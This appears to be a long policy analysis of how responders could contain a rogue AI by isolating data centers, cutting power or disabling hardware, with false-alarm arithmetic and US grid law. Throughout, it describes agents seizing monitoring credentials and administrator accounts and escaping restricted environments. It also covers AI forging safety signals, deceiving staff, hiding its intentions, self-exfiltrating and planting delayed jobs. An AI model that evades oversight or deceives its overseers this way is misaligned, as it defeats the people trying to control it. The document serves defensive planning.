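Emergency equipment can fail, and a capable AI may sabotage it. Gruetzemacher proposes that a compromised automatic safety mechanism should leave the system disconnected rather than running.

A data center's outside links could stay open only while a separate control system keeps sending a signal that all is well. If the signal stops, the links close, so an AI that disables the control system cuts itself off. Railway air brakes work the same way. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a train with a burst hose stops. An ordinary switch disconnects only when it receives an order, so the AI could stay online by blocking the order.

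The July incident somewhat supports this proposal, since the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. But an AI with the right credentials might also forge the signal, which would keep the links open while the staff believed everything was normal. The control system therefore has to be on separate equipment that the AI cannot log in to.

This design also turns every fault in the control system into an outage. Anyone, including an ordinary criminal, could take the site offline just by interrupting the signal. That risk is tolerable for a research cluster but much larger for a site that hospitals use.

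### Automatic cuts and false alarms

An automatic cut is faster because no one has to decide to make it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. He compares these breakers to the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. Against a hostile AI, he prefers deliberate steps that officials authorize and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

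That division works poorly during the self-exfiltration window. The AI is hostile, so under it people should decide, but the AI may need only minutes to copy itself out. A sensible compromise is to automate the first cut at a single site and require a person's approval for anything wider and for reconnecting. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automating the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power across a country, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

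False alarms will be common even with a good monitor. Suppose it checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. It raises ten false alarms every day. If a real escape attempt happens once a year, there are about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that acting would prevent and *C* is the cost of acting for nothing. With these numbers, *H* has to be at least 3,650 times *C*. If pausing one test run by mistake costs $100, the rule makes sense whenever a real escape would do more than $365,000 of damage. If cutting off a cloud region by mistake costs $38 million, the low estimate of insured losses from Amazon's 2025 outage, a real escape would have to do about $140 billion of damage.

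The operator could wait for two monitors to agree before cutting off anything large. If their false alarms were independent, both would flag the same harmless run only once in about 27 years. But requiring agreement would miss more real attempts. According to Axios, Anthropic reported that its monitoring missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. If two monitors each independently caught half of the attempts, requiring both to agree would catch only a quarter.

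OpenAI's new procedure leaves the decision with people but gives them a deadline. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are still unsure should therefore pause the activity, whereas in June they let the test continue. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These procedures go further than isolation because they stop the model's work, but they face the same problem with false alarms.

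If both steps take their full 30 minutes, an hour passes. In that time, an AI could send four complete copies of a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second, but less than 5 percent of one copy at 100 megabits per second. Over the slower line, it could send about a third of the compressed version. OpenAI's deadline is therefore short enough only if the outgoing line is slow. Automation alone would not have fixed the July response, because the alert came on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. An automatic stop on June 27 would have prevented the break-in.

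For the most dangerous tests, the operator can cut the connection before the test begins, without waiting for an alarm or a decision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that these plants often physically separate critical systems from the internet. In Khlaaf's view, OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. OpenAI now bars its riskiest research workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except to a service with stored copies of web content, but another research model still got out of a restricted environment in September. A model that serves the public needs an outgoing connection all day, so its operator has to rely on a tight limit and a quick alarm.

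## What isolated machines can still do

Even if the operator cuts every link before any copy of the AI leaves, the isolated machines still have electricity, stored files and a fast network between them. The case for isolation then depends on its fifth premise, that what happens inside the data centers does no unacceptable harm before somebody deals with it.

### Which work stops and which continues

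A training run reads data from storage and regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model. It also relies on a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and restarts the run after a fault, and on a login service that checks that the run may open its files. Operators can host each of these systems on site or in another building, and that choice largely determines how long the run lasts after the network is cut.

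| What is kept elsewhere | What happens to a training run after the cut |
|---|---|
| The training data | It stops when the data already on site runs out |
| Storage for saved copies | It continues until a fault, then has no recent copy to restart from |
| The scheduler | It continues, but nobody can start new jobs or restart failed ones in the usual way |
| The login service | It continues until its temporary credentials expire, often within hours |

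If all four are on site, the run can go on for weeks.

Amazon's 2025 outage shows that existing work can continue even when new work cannot start. Amazon reported that customers could not launch new virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software on a larger one) in Northern Virginia from 2:25 to 10:36 a.m.

An isolated data center mostly stops serving AI models, because the requests come from outside. But agents can keep working if their controlling software and tools are all on site. For example, an agent that writes and tests code on internal servers could carry on as before.

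An operator could keep the scheduler and the login service outside the data center, so that cutting the network would also wind down the computing within hours. This should work against a model that stays within its permissions. It would do much less against one that has taken over administrator accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because an administrator can start jobs without the scheduler. With this setup, an ordinary network fault could also stop legitimate work.

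Restricted machines can still be useful for research, which should reassure developers more than responders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how laws provide for stopping dangerous technology, gives an example from August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and continued developing it.

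### Facebook's data centers on October 4, 2021

The Facebook outage of 2021 is the best-known case of data centers losing their network while their machines stayed on. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a faulty maintenance command had caused the outage and that a bug had kept an audit program from blocking it. Cloudflare wrote in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that, from outside, it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once.

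Power use at individual isolated data centers fell by tens of megawatts, probably because much of their work was answering users and no requests were arriving. An isolated site in the middle of a training run would not show this drop.

Responders who have lost their normal monitoring could use the electricity meter to estimate whether the chips are still running. If, an hour after the cut, a 500-megawatt site still draws nearly 500 megawatts, its chips are probably busy. A low reading is weaker evidence that the AI has stopped, because one copy of a model needs only a few chips.

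The outage also cut the engineers off from their own tools. Facebook's domain name servers were still working, but their software withdrew them from the internet when the servers could no longer reach the data centers. Without domain names, many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. Employees lost company email and internal messaging, and some could not enter their offices because their digital badges had failed, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

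After an emergency cut, people on site would need local copies of the tools, a list of the machines, mechanical keys, and a phone that works without the company network.

CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that intruders may read an organization's messages to learn whether they have been discovered, and may spread further if they see a cut coming. An AI with access to staff chat could do the same, so responders should plan the cut by phone and make it everywhere at once.

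Facebook feared that switching everything back on at once could cause a sudden jump in power use and endanger anything from electrical systems to caches, the stores of frequently used data. It restored its services gradually, drawing on "storm" drills in which engineers take a service, a data center or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, but the restoration caused no further systemwide failures.

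### How much computing fits behind the cut

Consider an isolated cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, then in one day (86,400 seconds) the cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Training GPT-4 likely took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The isolated cluster would perform that many in about six days.

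Some real sites are much faster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month, or one every 32 hours. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach more than 225 runs a month, or about one every three hours, by the end of 2027.

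GPT-4's training used little computing by current standards, though. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, and about 30 models would have passed that level by the start of 2027 if the trend continued. A training run of that size would take 29 days on the cluster of 100,000 chips and less than a week at the Atlanta site.

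If an AI in a disconnected data center could control the training software, it might continue a training run already under way or retrain itself on a narrower skill, which takes far less computing than training a new model from scratch.

It could also use the chips to run more instances. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips achieve only 10 percent of their top speed, since serving usually uses them less efficiently than training. The cluster would then write 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million instances writing 50 tokens per second each. The instances could spend the isolation planning how to get out or what to do afterward.

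### What limits self-improvement inside

The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model would be. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total once the earlier experiments are included. An isolated AI would have to run its experiments on the same chips, so a six-day training run might need weeks of preparation.

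The AI would also be limited to the data already on the site and whatever it wrote itself. That might be enough to improve at mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. That data would be much less useful for learning how a particular hospital's network has changed since the cut, or how people outside are responding.

The hardware would also deteriorate, because chips and cables in a large cluster fail regularly and somebody has to replace them. If staff stopped doing repairs, a large training run would slow down, but they could not count on this to stop a few instances of the AI that needed only a handful of working machines.

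A model's permissions inside the site probably matter most. A model that can only answer requests cannot change its own weights, no matter how many chips the site has. A long isolation would be much safer if the serving machines were separate from the training machines and the weights were stored where running models could not alter them. Operators have to set this up before the site is cut off, and internal barriers can still fail, as they did when agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets.

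An AI isolated for a few hours has little opportunity to improve itself. If it runs for several days on a large cluster, responders can no longer assume it is the same system they cut off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can take precautionary steps on warning signs alone, so responders don't need to understand the incident before acting. The obvious step is for staff on site to stop all training jobs as soon as the links are down. If they cannot do that, or cannot confirm that it worked, they have to end the computing another way, such as by cutting the power.

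### People and building systems

An isolated AI can still influence anyone who reads what it writes. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may keep using the methods that first got it out of control, including persuasion and deception. The staff may be tired and frightened, and the AI may know more about the machines than they do. It could offer a plausible diagnosis or warn that hospital patients will die unless somebody restores one connection, and either claim might be true.

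Responders can reduce this risk by not asking the AI for help. Investigators can read copied logs on separate computers instead of talking to the running model, and reconnecting a cable should require more than one person. These rules would be hard to follow for three weeks while customers are calling about the outage.

An AI without an outside link could also affect the world a second way, through the data center's building systems. Cooling, door locks, fire alarms and backup generators all have computer controls. If those controls share a network with the AI's machines, cutting the cables at the edge of the site leaves the AI connected to them.

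Even a model with no access to the controls might affect the equipment through the work it gives the chips. According to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), the volatile power demands of AI workloads already cause batteries, generators and cooling units to malfunction or wear out early. This damage is unintended, and whether an AI could cause it on purpose is more speculative. Doing so would also endanger the machines the AI runs on. The more practical worry is that an AI could delay people trying to reach those machines. Facebook's badge failure kept staff out of offices without any adversary, so manual controls for doors and cooling are worth having even if no AI interferes.

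### Action that waits for the links to return

Some of what the AI started before the cut, such as an email or a payment, may be waiting in a queue. Ordinary software saves messages it cannot send and tries again later, so they could go out within seconds of reconnection even if the model had stopped running days before.

An AI that expects people to restore the network can also prepare for it. It could schedule a job for the day the links return, change a backup that engineers are likely to use, or leave instructions in a file that another AI system will read. Responders would have to clear the queues, cancel the scheduled jobs and treat everything written during isolation as suspect.

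Outside the site, simple programs that the AI installed earlier may keep running, and orders it placed may go ahead. The isolated AI cannot adjust them to what responders do while the cut lasts, so that is a good time to look for them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that watermarks and tools for detecting AI-written text might help locate rogue systems. It also suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, which would make it harder for an AI to acquire computing power, money or human helpers. If responders reconnect the site before they finish searching, the AI may regain contact with whatever they missed.

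### Why leave the machines on at all

The best reason not to switch everything off immediately, despite these risks, is to preserve evidence. CISA tells victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment, to disconnect infected computers and to power them down only if they cannot disconnect them. Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold the only traces of what the attacker did.

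An AI site holds more evidence in working memory than an ordinary office does, and cutting the power erases it. This memory may contain an agent's current instructions, its notes on the task, passwords it is using, and programs it never saved to disk. Without this evidence, investigators might not learn which outside accounts the AI held or whether it was working with other agents. According to Perez, cutting the power can also destroy or corrupt the logs.

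Investigators could not copy everything, because the memory attached to 100,000 H100s alone comes to about 8,000 terabytes. CISA recommends capturing the memory of a sample of affected devices and taking a snapshot of cloud storage. The same approach would work here, starting with the machines that ran the suspicious agents.

An AI left running may also delete evidence of what it did. Perez notes that agents, unlike earlier machines, can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop them depends. Investigators therefore need to copy the most important records quickly, onto equipment the AI cannot reach. After that, preserving evidence is mostly no longer a reason to keep the computers running. CISA's advice is for ransomware, which does not become more capable while investigators examine it, as an AI might, so the advice fits the first hours of an AI incident better than the third week.

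The second reason to leave the power on when cutting a site's links is to protect customers' data. Databases can finish writing and close their files properly, which avoids the damage an abrupt shutdown could cause. Customers cannot reach their records, but the records are intact. An AI that has permission to change or delete them could still do so, so operators should withdraw such permissions as soon as they can.

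A mistaken cut is also fairly easy to reverse. Staff can reconnect the cables and bring services back in stages, as Facebook did. The outage still does some harm, but it doesn't destroy a half-finished training run or damage any chips. Operators can therefore act on weaker evidence than a more destructive measure would require. Even if only one in a hundred of a monitor's alarms is real, an alarm could justify disconnecting a research cluster for an hour.

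### Why containment alone does not end the danger

Gruetzemacher argues against turning the network back on too early. Containment takes away infrastructure the AI needs but doesn't change the AI's goals or abilities, so lifting containment without neutralizing the threat "resets the clock" to the conditions before the cut.

If the AI made a second attempt after reconnection, people would know what it had done the first time and could watch for it. But the AI might also have learned from its failure, and it would have had the whole period of isolation to prepare. Cutting the network and then simply reconnecting it therefore gains time but doesn't necessarily leave people better off.

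The difficulty of neutralization depends on what went wrong. If many agents got into a harmful loop by reacting to one another, engineers may only need to shut down the channel the agents used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting such systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions and keeping them there until people have verified that the problem is gone.

An AI that actively opposes its operators is much harder to deal with. It has a reason to appear harmless, so its good behavior during isolation is weak evidence that it is safe. Gruetzemacher expects that a hidden AI would probably stay hidden, and that people would then be very tempted to restore the infrastructure.

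Gruetzemacher also considers Vermeer's proposal for specialized AI tools that hunt down a rogue AI. These may suit neutralization better than containment because they need not work immediately. But such a tool would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so responders might have two systems to worry about.

The surest methods are to make the containment permanent or to replace the equipment. Either would be ruinous across a country's networks but is conceivable at one site. Replacing 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3 billion, based on the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty of about $500,000 for sixteen. Erasing the storage and reinstalling all the software, including the low-level code built into the equipment, would cost far less. It would probably be enough in most cases, because an AI is made up of files, and people can erase every file when all the machines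 are in one building.

### What would justify reconnecting

Laws offer very little guidance on this. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere, and found seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully sets out what people must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to halt "in a safe state" but does not define one.

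One recent case involved a structured return to service, though the models had not escaped control. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

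Perez treats this as a rare example of reopening step by step, based on evidence. That evidence would be too weak for a misaligned AI, because blocking one observed behavior does not show that its cause is gone. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about in early July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet about two days later.

CISA's checklist is a better model. It has organizations rebuild their systems from standard copies, reset the passwords and fix the weaknesses, after which a designated official declares the incident over according to established criteria. They then reconnect only clean systems, starting with critical services. Adapted to an isolated AI site, the conditions for reconnecting might be:

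1. **Investigators can explain the incident.** They know what the AI did, when it began and how it got past its restrictions.
2. **No copy of the suspect model is running.** Staff have checked every machine for forgotten versions, like the one OpenAI found in late July.
3. **The software comes from before the trouble began.** This can be a long way back. In OpenAI's case, a backup from the week before the break-in would not have been safe.
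4. **The AI's outside access is gone.** Companies have canceled its accounts and credentials and searched for programs it left behind.
5. **Somebody independent has checked the work.** The site's owner loses money every day it stays disconnected and should not be the only judge.

The first condition will probably be the hardest to meet. Developers often cannot say why a model behaved as it did, and a retrained version might only have learned to hide the behavior. In that case, the operator can still move a copy of the suspect weights to separate offline machines for study, erase them from the data center, and reconnect it with an older or different model that does not share the fault.

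Responders could then restore the links one at a time, starting with a slow connection that can carry only a few kinds of traffic, and monitor each stage before moving to the next. If they detect unexplained attempts to send data out, they can cut the link again. Each stage has to last longer than the owner will want, because an AI that hid its intentions through three weeks of isolation can keep hiding them for the first afternoon after reconnection.

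## Cutting the power instead

If staff cannot stop the computing inside an isolated data center, or confirm that it has stopped, they can cut the electricity. Chips cannot compute without power, so the AI can no longer plan, improve itself or persuade anyone in the building. But engineers design most large data centers to keep running when the grid fails, so disconnecting a site from the grid may not stop the computing.

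### What a power cut stops

When the machines lose power, they lose whatever was in working memory, including the running copies of the model. The weights stay on disk, and anyone who restores the power can load them again. A power cut is therefore still containment, though it achieves the first three of the four possible results, the third being that the AI no longer computes.

Responders could accidentally restart the AI when they restore power. Operators often set servers to start automatically when the power returns, and scheduling software may then resume the interrupted jobs. Investigators who want to examine the disks should remove them first, or start the machines one at a time with the network still disconnected.

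With every machine off, a forgotten modem or management line no longer matters much, because no model is running behind it. A power cut also stops an AI from causing harm through the power line, which network isolation leaves connected. IFP, a think tank, points out that an aluminum smelter can change its electricity use only slowly, whereas a data center's chips can add or drop gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second. An AI that controlled the jobs at a very large site could in principle disturb the regional grid without sending any data out. It is speculative whether an AI would do this on purpose, but it is one of the few ways a perfectly isolated site could still harm people far away.

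### Who cuts it

The operator can cut power most precisely, because its staff can switch off one rack, one hall or the whole building. They also control the grid connection, batteries and generators, and many data halls have an emergency button that disconnects the machines from all three at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests unplugging only the AI chips while other machines keep their power, and using cameras or inspectors to confirm that the chips are unplugged. It also advises against putting AI chips in the same building as other important computing.

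But the operator has to be willing to cut the power. It is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams, and they have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs, according to *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers. The record from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June despite an alert, but the company paused the training of its most capable models after the escape in September.

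A utility can disconnect a site without help from anyone inside by opening the breakers at the substation that supplies it. A very large campus often has its own substation, so the neighbors may keep their power. But the utility controls only the grid supply, and its meter will read zero whether the chips have stopped or are running at full speed on diesel generators. To tell which, responders outside would need other evidence, such as the sound of the generators or thermal images of the cooling equipment.

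The third kind of power cut is a deliberate regional blackout, for an emergency in which nobody knows which buildings to disconnect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists shutting down parts of the grid as a last-resort option to research, and says it is unclear whether this is technically feasible. Homes, shops and traffic lights would lose power immediately, and most mobile phone masts within hours, while data centers with full fuel tanks could run for days. A blackout would work better against copies of the AI on home computers, which rarely have backup power, but those copies have very little computing power.

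### When the grid supply stops

These durations are typical for a data center with full backup at its normal load. Individual sites vary a lot.

| Source of power | When it takes over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | At once | About 5 to 15 minutes |
| Flywheels, at sites that use them instead | At once | Some seconds, until a diesel engine starts |
| Diesel generators | Usually within a minute | About 1 to 3 days on stored fuel |
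| Generators with fuel deliveries | When the stored fuel runs low | As long as trucks arrive and the engines hold up |

The batteries supply power until the generators start. The *Incident Review* by NERC (the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid) describes the arrangements. Some sites have large battery units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, and others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack. In a flywheel system, a heavy spinning wheel keeps the electricity flowing while a clutch connects the engine.

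Fuel is the weak point of a site that runs on diesel. A generator burns roughly 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 168,000 gallons a day, or around twenty tanker trucks. Police could stop the trucks at the gate, and the site would lose power when its tanks ran out, perhaps two days later.

That estimate assumes the site keeps all its machines running. Two days of fuel for 100 megawatts would in theory supply 1 megawatt for 200 days, though generators waste some fuel when they run below capacity. One megawatt is enough to run and cool about 40 copies of a model that needs sixteen H100s. If the AI could switch off everything it didn't need, the diesel might last for months.

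Not all data center equipment has backup power, and the newest AI sites may have less of it than ordinary data centers. Microsoft has said that the grid at its Atlanta site is reliable enough that it can save money by omitting generators and battery systems for the AI chips. A utility could therefore stop those chips almost immediately by cutting the power. Before relying on a grid cut, responders need to know which machines at a site have backup power and how long it lasts.

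### Sites with their own power plants

Cutting grid power may do very little at a site that generates its own electricity. To get Colossus running quickly, xAI set up as many as 35 natural-gas turbines, according to an AI Incident Database article that describes imagery obtained by an environmental law group. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines also power the later expansion. Other developers are also turning on-site generation from a backup into a permanent supply, according to Vincent (2026) in *Power First*.

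Gas usually arrives by pipeline, so the turbines don't depend on an on-site tank that would run empty after two days. To stop them, responders would have to get the gas company to close a valve, or enter the site and shut them down by hand. Closing the valve has few side effects if the pipe serves only the data center, but it involves another company with its own contracts and regulator. A site that also has a grid connection stays powered until it loses both supplies, and then its batteries and any diesel generators.

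### What happened in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues' white paper on rogue AI cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. These are probably among three events that PJM, the grid operator for much of the area from Chicago to Virginia, has recorded in Northern Virginia since 2024.

In the first, on the evening of July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment at both ends kept switching the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault pulled the local voltage far below normal for less than a tenth of a second.

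Many data centers count such dips. After a set number, typically three in a minute, they switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid. The total reached about 1,500 megawatts, from 60 data centers according to Data Center Dynamics, and most of it did not return for hours. The data centers' own controls, not the utilities, had disconnected them to protect the machines.

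The second event was on February 17, 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. In the third, at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, another line fault sent about 3,800 megawatts to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

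These events are strong evidence that disconnecting a data center from the grid often leaves its computers running. They also suggest that a deliberate cut could affect the grid's other customers. When a large customer disconnects, power plants are suddenly producing more electricity than is being used, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Lauby compared a loss of this size to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

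In 2024 the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, which NERC did not consider worrying. In July 2026 the first group of data centers to disconnect raised the voltage so much that a second group disconnected too, removing another 1,099 megawatts of demand. PJM still rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

Grid stability is therefore a weak reason not to cut off a single site. The computing hardware at New Carlisle, the largest AI data center, draws roughly a quarter of the load that left the grid that morning, and operators who know about a cut in advance can turn power plants down first. Disconnecting many sites in one region at once would be riskier, because the disturbance could spread as it did in 2026. NERC also warns that large customers must reconnect gradually, so responders should agree on a schedule with the grid operator before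 they restore power.

Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for customers such as data centers by December 31, 2026. NERC will probably add rules in 2027 on how well data centers must stay connected during brief voltage dips. Those rules should stop data centers from disconnecting from the grid over a minor fault, but they won't make a site easier to shut down, because it will still have its own generators.

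### The cyber agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues imagined an attack on hospitals and utilities to find out when officials would want to cut the power. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm runs the attacking agent on rented machines in a colocation data center. The agent then extracts payments from its victims under the guise of consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders.

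Colgan and colleagues think a power cut matters most for a moderately dangerous system like this one, running on hardware that people can identify. The developer can't stop the software, and the emergency is not extreme enough for anyone to set the law aside.

They find five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. For example, responders may not be able to locate the machines, or backup power could keep them running. The rest of the problem is largely legal and institutional, because it is unclear who could give the order and who would have to obey it.

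If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". In their example, the landlord could switch off the firm's racks in a few minutes without affecting the other tenants. The utility could only disconnect the whole building, and the landlord's generators would then start. Responders would still need the landlord's help to stop the generators, so a court order to the landlord would achieve much more than one to the utility.

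However, even an urgent court order could easily take a day, while a copy took 30 to 60 minutes under favorable conditions in the replication tests by Air and colleagues. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Going to court is therefore a reasonable way to stop an agent that depends on its rented machines, but a poor choice if the agent can find new machines by itself.

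### What US electricity law allows

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) summarizes the white paper as finding that US law offers essentially no way to cut a data center's power quickly because of a rogue AI. Grid rules don't account for the possibility that software in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Utilities can generally disconnect a customer immediately if its wiring is dangerous, but in this emergency the wiring would be safe.

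Authority over the power supply is also divided. A lawyer's article in Bloomberg Government, *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*, explains that connecting a new data center to the transmission system is a federal matter, while the states control the terms on which it buys electricity. An official who wanted to cut off a site quickly would first have to work out which regulator to contact.

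In 2026, the federal government authorized moving data centers off the grid to prevent blackouts, rather than to contain an AI. During a cold snap in January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright allowed the grid operator PJM to direct data centers and other large facilities to switch on their backup generators (Bloomberg Government, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorizations between May and July for PJM and another grid operator, neither of which had needed to use them during the summer's heat waves. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another order in October.

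The summer order for PJM comes closest to a forced disconnection. According to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026), it lets PJM call on utilities to help large customers start their backup supplies, including by disconnecting those customers from the grid "where lawful". The order exempts backup generation that serves hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment and similar needs.

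These orders would do almost the opposite of what responders trying to stop an AI want, because they rely on the data centers' ability to keep running. They might still help responders prepare. A grid operator that may have to move large customers to backup power needs a current list of those customers, contacts at each, and the essential services that depend on them. Responders to an AI emergency would need the same information.

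Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the AI in about four-fifths of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element for agents was mostly the technical ability to stop them, while for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal or institutional. Classifications by language models are only rough evidence, but Virginia's generators also show that legal authority may not be enough. If Congress gave officials the power to disconnect a site, the site could still run on its diesel generators. Perez proposes emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever somebody could halt it. That duty would have to cover on-site power to be of much use here.

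### Electricity as a lever

Some people who work on AI governance are more optimistic about controlling electricity. Nobody can quietly move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, whereas someone can copy a model in minutes or smuggle chips across a border. Such a site needs land, transformers, cooling and a grid connection, and the owner usually has to apply for permits years before the first chip arrives. Governments therefore know where the largest sites are, and they can refuse a connection or attach conditions to it.

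Those conditions could fix much of what makes a grid cut weak today. Before connecting a large AI site, a regulator could require the owner to list its generators and fuel, install a switch that disconnects every source of power at once, and prove in regular tests that the switch works. The regulator could also require the owner to say which hospitals or banks would lose services if the site lost power. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility, already treats cryptocurrency mining as a separate category of electricity use, so there is precedent for a utility asking what a customer's computers are for.

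Cutting the power is also useful because it doesn't depend on software. An AI that has taken over the monitoring system and every administrator account still can't run on a chip without power. A hand-operated breaker can work even when the safeguards in the model and the network have all failed, as long as the AI can't control the breaker remotely or talk someone out of using it.

Control over electricity is most effective against large training runs and large populations of agents. The sixteen H100s that can run a very large open model draw only about 20 kilowatts with their servers, less than a public fast charger for electric cars, and no utility would notice that load in an office building. Developers who are tired of waiting for a grid connection also have a good reason to build their own gas plants, and tougher conditions on connections would give them another, unless the conditions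 also applied to on-site plants. This control works best if governments use it before an emergency, when an owner still needs their permission.

### Which premises a power cut still needs

The argument for a complete power cut doesn't depend on the second premise of the argument for isolation, that the AI needs outside links to do serious harm. Once the last machine stops, it doesn't depend on the fifth premise either, that what goes on inside does no unacceptable harm. Until then the fifth premise still applies, which may be for days if a site has generators.

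Cutting the power changes the third premise, because responders then have to cut every source of power instead of every data link. Power sources are usually easier to find, since a generator is loud, hot and about the size of a truck, while a modem fits in a pocket.

Responders still have to know every site where the AI runs (the first premise) and stop it before a copy leaves (the fourth). Cutting only grid power can make the fourth premise harder to satisfy than network isolation does. The switch to backup power alerts the AI that something is wrong, and if the data links stay up, it can send its weights elsewhere until the backup fuel runs out.

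It is also harder to ensure that the cut does less harm than the AI would, because a sudden loss of power can damage customers' data and erases evidence that isolation would preserve. An operator probably needs only fairly modest evidence to justify switching off one hall of AI chips. Before blacking out a region, officials would need to be nearly certain that the AI is about to do something worse and that the blackout would stop it.

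## Disabling or destroying hardware, and which measure to use first

Cutting the cables or the power leaves the chips intact, so someone can turn everything back on. Harsher measures act on the hardware itself, from pulling one server's power cord to setting off nuclear weapons in space. The most violent ones add surprisingly little containment.

### Unplugging chosen machines

Staff who know which servers run the suspect model can unplug those and leave the rest of the building running. But scheduling software may restart a stopped job on a neighboring machine, so staff should stop the scheduler first or unplug every AI chip in the hall.

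Fifty people could shut down 100,000 H100s in a little over four hours, assuming eight chips to a server (12,500 servers) and one minute per server. Switching off whole rows at the breaker would be much faster. Outsiders can check the result without seeing any of the site's data. AI chips need special racks, cooling and networking, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not running, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

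Staff can also leave the servers on and unplug the network between them. For treaty verification, the same work proposes dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry text but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. In an emergency, staff could unplug the connections between pods. This would stop any large training run, but the machines would keep their power and the contents of their memory. Each pod could still run eight copies of a model that needs sixteen H100s, but copies in different pods could no longer work together.

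### Chips that stop by themselves

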